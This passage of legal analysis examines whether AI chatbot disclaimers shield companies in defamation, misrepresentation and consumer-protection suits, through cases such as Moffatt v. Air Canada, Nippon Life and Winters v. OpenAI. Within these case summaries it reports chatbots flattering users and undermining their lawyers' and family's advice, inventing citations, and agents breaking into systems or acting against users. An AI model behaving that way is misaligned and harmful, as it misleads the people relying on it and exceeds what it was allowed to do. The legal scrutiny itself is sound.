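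Better models make the problem worse in one respect, because errors become more surprising while the warning stays the same. Suppose a chatbot is right about people in 98 of every 100 answers. Even a reader who takes "may produce inaccurate information" seriously has good reason to believe any one answer, especially if it names a court and a date. A person described in one of the two wrong answers can therefore lose a job even though the warning was true and the reader was sensible. Defamation law has never given much protection to speakers who hedge this way. A newspaper that prints an accusation as an unconfirmed rumour can generally still be liable for it.

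The user's request is often a better guide than a disclaimer to how the user will understand the answer. Henderson and colleagues imagine several prompts about a man called Brian Lee. Someone who asks for a story about Lee committing a robbery knows that the result is fiction, so the answer does not defame him. Someone who asks what crimes Lee has committed wants facts, but sees the same disclaimer.

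If Riehl had republished the accusation on AmmoLand.com, his readers would not have seen the warning under ChatGPT's text box. Henderson and colleagues suggest that an effective disclaimer may then increase the user's own liability, because it puts the user on notice that the information might be wrong. AEI, an American think tank that welcomed the ruling, argues that this is a good result because it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and gives journalists a reason to check the output.

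That division of responsibility works if the journalist can be held to it. AEI thinks relying on a chatbot would be reckless as well as negligent. Henderson and colleagues are less sure, because a person who trusted the AI may also lack the necessary state of mind, particularly if the victim is a public figure. Then nobody would be liable. They also warn that even a negligence rule could encourage companies, instead of improving accuracy, to write more boilerplate so they can argue that no one could reasonably have relied on the output.

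### Wolf River, Starbuck and a case in arbitration

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after learning through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, blaming Google's AI systems for the claim.

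If the customers confirm this account, Wolf River can show that they believed what they read and that it lost money as a result. Wolf River would probably also count as a private figure and need to prove only negligence. Google could still point to technical precautions and to any warning that accompanied the answer, but it could not argue that the readers disbelieved the answer. Google moved the case to federal court, and Haynes Boone reported that Wolf River's request to return it to state court was pending in July 2025. No ruling on the defamation claim or on any disclaimer has been reported.

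Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, settled a lawsuit against Meta in August 2025, a few months after filing it, so that case produced no ruling on the question. That October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools. They included false reports that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage Delaware judges ask only whether success is possible, not whether it is likely.

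Google relied on *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) found it of little help, because Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. Also, unlike under the Georgia approach, a plaintiff in Delaware need not prove that the recipient believed the statement, so Starbuck's case did not fail for lack of a reader who said they believed it.

Google also asked Adams to accept the contents of its disclaimers without formal proof. She declined because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and she could not tell which notices had appeared to which users. She wanted to know how prominent the disclaimer was at the time, what it said, and whether and how people researching Starbuck had seen it. She did not decide the legal effect of the disclaimers, but a company that wants to rely on them will need records of these details.

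Starbuck's strongest argument is that he had already complained to Google. He posted about false statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about them. He then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements were made. In *Walters*, nobody at OpenAI had heard of the error before the lawsuit. Henderson and colleagues had suggested that a company might be liable if it knew that its software regularly produced a particular false statement and did nothing about it. A general disclaimer is a weak defence in that situation because it does not correct the statement the company knows to be false. Starbuck will have to show that his letters identified these statements, or at least very similar ones, and that they reached people who could act on them.

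Other parts of Starbuck's case look weak. His figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements came from Google's own AI, as did the supposed admission that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams accepted both at this stage because she had to draw inferences in his favour. If he cannot support them with records or testimony, a later judge may well give them no weight. He also has to identify people who received the statements, and the complaint does not name the two who approached him in 2025. Claims Journal (2026) correctly reported that the decision could leave Google liable, though Google had agreed only for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

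Contract terms can matter when the person defamed is also a customer. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. Battle had agreed to Microsoft's terms, and the court sent his claim to arbitration. Walters's claim did not depend on any agreement between him and OpenAI. OpenAI used its terms as evidence of what Riehl knew, and nobody argued that Riehl's agreement could waive Walters's rights.

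### Whose statement is it?

German courts have focused more on whether the company made the statement than on how much the reader trusted it. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, which then ran Grok, at the request of the campaign group Campact. Grok's account on the social network X had falsely stated that taxpayers' money funded the group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own, even though software had composed it. On that reasoning, a warning about accuracy offers little defence, because a company that says its statements may be wrong has still made them.

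The Munich Regional Court dealt more directly with the user's duty to check. Two local publishers objected to the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. If someone followed Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" to the publishers' names, the summary falsely linked them to scams (UTS, 2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the summary had sections on the features of the alleged fraud and on what readers could do about it. A search on 10 February 2026, after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, returned much the same text.

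Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this on 28 May 2026. It found that the summary was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW, and that nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. The system had combined material from several websites into an answer that none of them contained, so Google could not claim to be merely passing on other people's pages. The court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop. Each breach can cost up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

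Given the finding about unreliability, Google could put a prominent warning inside each summary and argue in a later case that readers now understand the text differently. But a warning would not change who wrote the summary, and a reader who sees a list of fraud indicators beside a publisher's name may well remember the list and forget the warning.

The contrast with Georgia comes partly from the remedy. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that it was careless, so the evidence of industry-leading effort that helped OpenAI would not have defeated the publishers' claim. After the Munich ruling, Google said it invests heavily in the quality of its summaries and that the vast majority are accurate. If the publishers sued for compensation, they would generally have to prove fault in Germany too, and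 evidence of such effort would matter more. Both German orders are preliminary, and Google said it would appeal the Munich one.

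## Advice that people acted on: Air Canada, Nippon Life and ChatGPT health claims

Mark Walters sued over a false statement that somebody else had read and disbelieved. Someone who believes a false answer, acts on it and suffers a loss has a different claim, called *negligent misrepresentation*. This claim requires reasonable reliance, so a user-judgement disclaimer threatens it more than any other claim discussed so far. A Canadian tribunal upheld such a claim over an airline's chatbot in 2024. Two American lawsuits from 2026 also concern advice that people acted on, one about a legal settlement and the other about a man's health.

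### What the claimant has to prove

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) sets out the five elements of negligent misrepresentation in Canadian law. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care; that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading; that it made the statement negligently; that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement; and that the reliance caused a loss.

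American law is similar but treats financial and physical harm differently. For financial loss, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* limits liability to a fairly small group the speaker meant to guide. For physical harm, the group is wider, and the injured person need not always be the one who relied. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), California's Supreme Court let a student sue school districts whose glowing references had helped a man get a job at her school, where he allegedly molested her, even though she had never seen the references. Florida required the claimants' own reliance in *Benavides*, so the reliance rule varies by state.

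A disclaimer does little to defeat some elements of a claim. A warning that output may be inaccurate does not make a false answer true, and it can help either side on the question of care.

A disclaimer can be more effective at preventing a duty of care from arising. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the English case that established liability for careless statements, an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances. The bank gave a favourable reference, marked "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty of care in this situation, but that this bank had declined to take one on by disclaiming responsibility.

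English courts are less willing to apply that reasoning to consumers. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a woman bought a modest house after paying for her lender's survey, which missed an unsupported chimney. She had signed a disclaimer, but the House of Lords held it unenforceable under a statute on unfair terms, partly because the surveyor knew that buyers of such houses rarely paid for a second survey. A chatbot company that knows its users seldom check answers is in much the same position as the surveyor, although its users often pay nothing.

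A disclaimer helps the company most on the question of reliance. A user who read the warning and doubted the answer did not rely on it. If she believed the answer, the company can argue that a sensible person would have checked it. A court would consider how specific the answer was, how much was at stake, how easily she could have checked it and whether anything should have made her suspicious. Under the *Restatement*, the victim of a deliberate lie can rely on it without investigating unless it is obviously false, but someone who sues over a careless statement must have taken ordinary care. A warning to check therefore gives a company more protection against a claim of carelessness than against a claim of deliberate lying.

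### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded requests made after the trip.

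Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Air Canada later refused a refund, although one of its representatives admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, usually without lawyers.

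Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and he held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was wrong, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the wrong answer had led to the loss.

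With the bereavement fare, the two flights would have cost $979.48, including taxes and fees. Rivers awarded the difference, $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

Moffatt won, but Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted clause would have protected Air Canada. The airline referred to its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the text, so he found that it had not proved a contractual defence. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and an Air Canada employee presented the airline's case. The decision is better evidence of how an ordinary adjudicator reacts to these arguments than of what an appeal court would do.

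A clear warning could have supplied the explanation that Rivers found missing. For example, the chat window could have displayed the notice "This assistant sometimes gets refund rules wrong. Read the Bereavement travel page before you book." The correct page was one click away, and a traveller who ignored that notice would have had trouble showing that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A general warning about possible mistakes would have been much weaker, because it would have given Moffatt no reason to suspect this answer more than any other, and it might only have reduced the damages. If Rivers had put 25% of the blame on Moffatt for not clicking the link, the damages would have fallen from $650.88 to $488.16.

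The reasoning applies less easily to ChatGPT. Air Canada made the refund rule, so a customer could expect its website to state the rule correctly. OpenAI doesn't control a user's legal settlement or health, and it tells users in its terms not to treat answers as professional advice. A customer who had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's refunds would have had a weaker case against OpenAI than Moffatt had against the airline.

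### A ban on advice that ChatGPT still gives

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a qualified professional is appropriately involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) calls it "more a change in wording". OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

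The clause may not even cover people who ask about their own problems. Its word "provision" most naturally means giving advice to somebody else, but someone who describes his symptoms to ChatGPT is receiving advice. Courts generally interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it, so OpenAI could have trouble proving that such a user broke the rule, let alone that he did so knowingly.

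Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government saw the clause as an attempt to move liability to users. One, Oliver Roberts, doubted that it would be enough, and thought OpenAI might sue a user for breaking the terms if the user accused it of malpractice. Another, Anthony Davis, said the clause would make malpractice claims harder because they depend on some kind of agreement to give legal advice. His prediction is sensible, but courts sometimes find a lawyer-client relationship without a formal agreement. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a malpractice verdict against a lawyer who had told a woman in one unpaid meeting that she had no case. It is harder to say whether a court would treat a company's software like that lawyer.

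The clause has a practical weakness as a defence to reliance, because few users read such policies, and those who do may find that ChatGPT answers questions the policy appears to forbid. A user could reasonably take a detailed reply as a sign that the question was acceptable. OpenAI could have had the model ask whether a lawyer or doctor was involved before it gave a personal plan. But it has a fair reason for not having the model refuse outright, because general information and tailored advice are hard to separate, and people who cannot afford a professional may benefit from both.

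The plaintiffs in both American lawsuits cite the October 2025 change as evidence that OpenAI could have acted sooner, although the events they complain about began months before it. The federal rule against using later precautions to prove fault may prevent the insurer from using the change this way, at least for harm that came before it. California's rule is more lenient in strict liability cases, which could help the pastor.

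### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, stopped paying in 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024, with Dela Torre giving up all claims over the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case permanently.

A year later she wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer wrote on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. According to Nippon Life (2026), she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT replied that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted. The judge denied it in February, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

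By then she was also suing two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that case. The insurer says she filed 21 more motions in the closed case and 44 motions and similar papers in the new one, and that one filing cites a court decision that does not exist. It says this has cost it about $300,000.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It claims that OpenAI committed tortious interference (intentionally and unjustifiably getting someone to break a contract), practised law without a licence and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process. It wants its $300,000 back, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

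Negligent misrepresentation is not on the list, and would have suited the facts badly. Nippon Life never believed anything ChatGPT wrote. Dela Torre did, and the insurer's loss was financial, so it could not use the rule that helped the student in *Randi W.*

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to rely on output as a substitute for professional advice. It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that the judge in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as a request to direct the complaint at people who misuse the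 chatbot.

Nippon Life did not accept OpenAI's terms, so the terms cannot waive its claims, but they can still serve as evidence. Tortious interference requires intent, and a company that tells its users to consult professionals can argue that it did not want them to break their settlements. This evidence is modest, because terms written for hundreds of millions of people reveal little about OpenAI's intent toward one woman's settlement.

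OpenAI has a stronger argument that it did not know about the settlement. Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, but that does not mean anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI monitors conversations, but the monitoring it describes is for harmful content, suspicious use and errors, and would not necessarily bring a private settlement to anyone's attention.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by calling ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" while also saying it merely predicts words. Those statements are compatible, since a calculator is useful without intending anything. The disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the claim about access to justice, because the people ChatGPT is supposed to help are those who represent themselves, and they usually have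 no lawyer to check the output. OpenAI can hardly call them unusual users either, since Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

The terms should matter least for the licensing claim. Licensing laws protect the public and the courts, so a customer cannot make unlicensed practice lawful by agreeing not to treat the advice as legal advice. LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, tells customers that it is not a law firm. But according to Bloomberg Government, South Carolina's Supreme Court cleared it in 2014 because it filled in forms with information from customers, which did not amount to legal advice. If the insurer is right, ChatGPT did much more than fill in forms for Dela Torre.

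Kalish thinks the case would be open and shut if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. Kalish may be right about the licensing question, but answering it would not settle whether the insurer could recover its legal fees from the friend. Kalish also notes that Nippon Life sued under an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person might be weaker under the 1917 law, which regulates what corporations do.

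In its reply, Nippon Life said that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool and showed its intent through the way it trained the model. It later cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which the insurer says contradicts the idea that the model merely predicts words. Evidence that agents can pursue a goal does not show that ChatGPT, let alone OpenAI, intended this settlement to be broken.

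If Dela Torre herself sued OpenAI for negligent misrepresentation, she would probably lose on reliance even without a disclaimer. When she asked ChatGPT about the letter, she already had her own lawyer's explanation of why the case was closed. After February 2025 she also had a judge's ruling. Frederick Riehl, who had the real legal complaint in *Walters*, also had better evidence than the chatbot's answer, but unlike Dela Torre he did not believe the chatbot.

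As of 9 October 2026 the judge had not ruled on OpenAI's motion, and no later ruling has been reported.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, did accept OpenAI's terms. He sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His allegations, set out in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), remain untested.

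Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for everyday matters and Bible study. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting his test results and offering a treatment plan without telling him to consult one. His lawyers include a graph in which these reminders become rarer as his use grows. The lawyers chose what to count, so OpenAI will want to examine the full record.

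In June 2025 Winters became so dizzy that he had to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It encouraged him, often in religious language, to recover in his recliner, and told him he was nowhere near the number of episodes that would be serious. On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was probably "not something dangerous", he collapsed with large blood clots in both lungs. His doctors blamed the clots on his lack of movement and doubted that he had ever had dysautonomia.

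Tech Justice Law pleads design defect and failure to warn under strict liability. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that Winters also accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He seeks damages and wants ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, halted until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not designed to substitute for a healthcare provider, according to a CBS report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Coverage in July and August mentioned no ruling.

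Winters was an adult and a paying subscriber from June 2025, so he cannot cancel the contract the way a minor's family can. The waiver would still face California's rule against contracting out of strict liability for physical injury if a court treats ChatGPT as a product. Strict liability also does not require him to prove that his reliance was reasonable. But he must prove that he actually relied on the advice, because his lawyers argue that reliance is how the defective design injured him. Whether he should have relied on it then becomes a question of comparative fault.

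OpenAI has good evidence on that question, much of it in Winters's own complaint. His wife is a registered nurse, and he told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. The screen also displayed the words "Check important info." A jury could well decide that a man who could barely stand, and whose friends wanted him to see a doctor, should have gone.

Winters has answers to this. Ambulance staff examined him on the day of the sermon and said he appeared stable, which made ChatGPT's reassurance more believable. Over six months he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he did not need a doctor. Asking the same system to review itself was a poor check, but the line on the screen did not include advice to ask elsewhere. And when he mentioned his church, ChatGPT praised him for choosing a path most people did not understand. Such praise could undo OpenAI's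 warning, as the antibiotic maker's promotion did in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis*. Here the alleged undercutting happened in the conversation itself and was directed at the people best placed to correct the mistake.

Causation may be harder for him to prove. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he was already ill before he followed the advice to stay in the recliner, and he stayed there partly because he felt faint whenever he got up. His best argument may then be that ChatGPT delayed a diagnosis. He would need medical evidence that doctors could have found the clots in June.

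The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes the suit as the first known attempt to make a general-purpose chatbot's maker liable for bad medical advice, but the plaintiffs in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* had already tried this in May 2026, over a fatal overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, they allege that ChatGPT recommended doses. They claim design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and also rely on a California law against AI that appears to give advice from a licensed medical professional. A disclaimer could matter more to the claim under that law than to the others, because it bears directly on whether users would think a licensed person was involved.

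### Whether warnings reach users and change what they do

Winters's account of vanishing reminders fits a wider trend, which Sharma and colleagues measured in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions), then searched the answers for statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for text questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

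The study did not count a suggestion to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some of the 99% of answers without one may still have cautioned users. The figures also exclude the permanent line beneath the chat box. They still weaken an argument that companies might make about reliance, because a company can say that every user sees a general warning but can rarely say that a recent model repeated it in the answer that caused the harm.

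Experiments suggest that wording and placement affect how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The standard disclaimer is even further removed from the answer, since it sits beneath the chat box.

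Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer more directly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They randomly assigned 400 people to different versions of a language model's advice on two tasks, solving logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimating quantities in pictures. Participants answered each question alone, saw the advice and answered again. One version added a general disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain passages and a third left the participant to work out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding which advice to accept. For the general disclaimer, this is roughly what one would expect, because it applies equally to good and bad answers.

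Medical answers are especially hard for laypeople to judge. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers from doctors and from an AI. Participants rated the AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. But the questions were other people's, and someone who was ill might judge the answers more carefully, or be desperate enough to trust them more.

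None of this makes reliance reasonable as a matter of law. Courts ask what a sensible person would do, and a common habit can still be careless. Suppose 80 in 100 people follow advice to take a wrong dose when there is no warning, and 60 follow it when there is one. The company will say that 20 people heeded the warning and the claimant should have too, while she will say that most people, including plenty of sensible ones, did what she did. A jury could accept either argument, but hers is stronger if the company had these figures and kept the same warning.

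What the user could have checked will often matter more. The woman who took methotrexate every day had a label on the bottle that contradicted the chatbot, and Dela Torre had her lawyer's letter. Moffatt had a link but no reason to think it led to a different answer. Winters had a nurse at home, but he alleges that the chatbot told him her advice might not be safe for him. That exchange came the day after he went to hospital, when she wanted him to enter rehabilitation, so it cannot explain why he stayed at home in June.

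## Consumer protection law: terms that contradict the advertising

Jake Moffatt won because he had believed a wrong answer and could prove what it cost him. A public authority that sues over advertising usually doesn't need to show that anyone believed the advertising and lost money as a result. A disclaimer helps the company only if it changes what reasonable consumers would understand from the advertising.

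### The American test for deception

Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something *material*, meaning something that matters to their decision. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

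Courts judge an advertisement by its *net impression*, which is what a reader takes from the whole of it. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds or rebates. It disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed one was signing up for internet access at a monthly fee. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed them, and fewer than 1% ever used the service. The Ninth Circuit held the mailing deceptive even though the small print was true.

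Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but "cannot cure a false claim". An advertisement for software that summarises contracts could properly add that the software works only in English, but it could not promise error-free summaries and then disclose in the terms of service that errors are possible.

Fine print protects a company better when its advertising is ambiguous. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over "Fruit Juice Snacks" whose packet showed fruits the snacks did not contain, because shoppers need not check a misleading front label against the ingredients. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court found the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle ambiguous, and expected a shopper who wondered what they meant to read the back. An AI company that relies on disclaimers will therefore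 want a court to find its slogans ambiguous rather than misleading.

A user's waiver or agreement to arbitrate does not bind a regulator. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue an employer over a worker's dismissal even though the worker had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency was not a party to that agreement. The court left open whether a private settlement could limit what the agency recovered for that worker.

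### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant. The state alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither, and that the advertisements did not disclose that it can be wrong. Several of the claims that Florida objects to look very different beside OpenAI's American terms:

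| OpenAI's promotion, as Florida describes it | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Under-18s need a parent's permission, and any use of output is at the user's "sole risk" |
| Social media posts present ChatGPT as a way to manage healthcare | Users must not treat output as a substitute for professional advice |
| A family tamale business uses ChatGPT for pricing, repairs and human resources | Users must check output, and must not use it to make decisions about a person's job |
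| Altman promotes GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Users must not treat output as a "sole source of truth or factual information" |

Some of these examples aren't contradictions. Experts make mistakes, so a company can praise a system's expertise and still tell users to check its work. OpenAI could also call Altman's line *puffery*, the legal term for boasts too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Whether the human resources example contradicts the terms depends on the task. Drafting a holiday policy complies with them, but choosing whom to dismiss probably doesn't.

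The healthcare posts are harder to reconcile with the terms. Someone who follows the advertisement may be going against the terms, which she is less likely to have seen. Florida also alleges that people can use ChatGPT without an account, before OpenAI has shown them any terms.

The claim about teenagers may be the easiest to test, because "by default" describes how the product is set up. Florida alleges that the free version does not check ages, that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations". OpenAI can answer that some protections for teenagers work without a linked account. A court would then have to decide how a reasonable parent would understand "safe by default". A parent could easily think it covers a teenager who signs up alone.

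Florida is not careful enough with the evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. It cites a 2025 study by the BBC and other public broadcasters for the claim that AI chatbots make errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure covers answers with any significant problem, most often missing or misleading sources. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Both figures combine results from four assistants, so neither is an error rate for ChatGPT.

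Florida also cites a 2026 medical study by Bean and colleagues, who gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of illnesses and asked them to name the condition and decide what to do. When the researchers tested the language models alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. This is stronger evidence against the healthcare advertising than against the models. It also suggests that a user's judgement can be a poor safeguard, because accuracy was much lower when ordinary people used the models.

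### Ten claims, and a gap in the consumer law

Florida brings ten claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for deception, unfairness, unconscionable conduct and collecting young children's data without parental consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (unreasonable harm to the public's health or safety).

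The state wants an order against further misrepresentation and failure to warn, and another on children's data. It also seeks restitution, damages including punitive damages, the surrender of profits, money to deal with the nuisance, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled subscribers as separate violations, the penalties alone could reach $100 million, and the $100 liability cap in OpenAI's terms would not limit them.

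The disclaimers could matter more to the unfairness claim. Florida has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits do not outweigh. OpenAI can argue that a user warned of possible errors could have avoided the harm by checking. The state claims that the company makes "no effort" to inform the public of the dangers. That is an overstatement, at least for the risk of false answers, and the state never mentions the line about mistakes beneath the chat box. But that line does not cover dependence or violence, and a bystander attacked by a user could not have avoided the injury by checking ChatGPT's answers.

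Florida's unconscionability claim concerns the contract itself. Florida courts require both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour one side. The state has a good argument on choice, since OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and children can hardly negotiate. On the second requirement, the state cites misleading safety claims and missing safeguards but does not identify any unfair term, although the liability cap and the "sole risk" clause were obvious candidates.

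Florida's consumer statute also excludes claims for personal injury or death. The state can use it to stop deceptive advertising and collect penalties, but compensation for a death requires another kind of claim. That probably explains why the attorney general added negligence and product liability, which again raise disputes over causation and whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI may also question whether a state can bring such claims for injuries to individual residents. The fraud claim depends on consumers having relied on the safety statements, but the state names nobody in Florida who used ChatGPT after reading them.

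The rulings so far have concerned only which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the claim about children's data raised questions of federal law. Cannon sent the case back to state court in September, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports, because a state consumer claim that borrows a federal standard did not give her jurisdiction.

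On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, from allowing minors in Florida to use the service, and from developing new models without independent safeguards. Only the first restriction follows directly from the law on deception. A judge could order OpenAI to correct an advertisement without deciding how it should build its next model. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the motion as under deliberation, and no decision has been reported.

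### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing poor tax advice and dangerous medical advice among other examples.

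Montana's suit also includes claims under the state's privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. All eight suits complain about "rogue" agents, meaning software that commits computer crimes or acts against its user's intentions. A user's duty to check output does little to prevent such acts.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that states had recently obtained $942 million from Meta through similar consumer protection claims. Meta settled, so that result does not establish how a judge would treat a chatbot's disclaimers.

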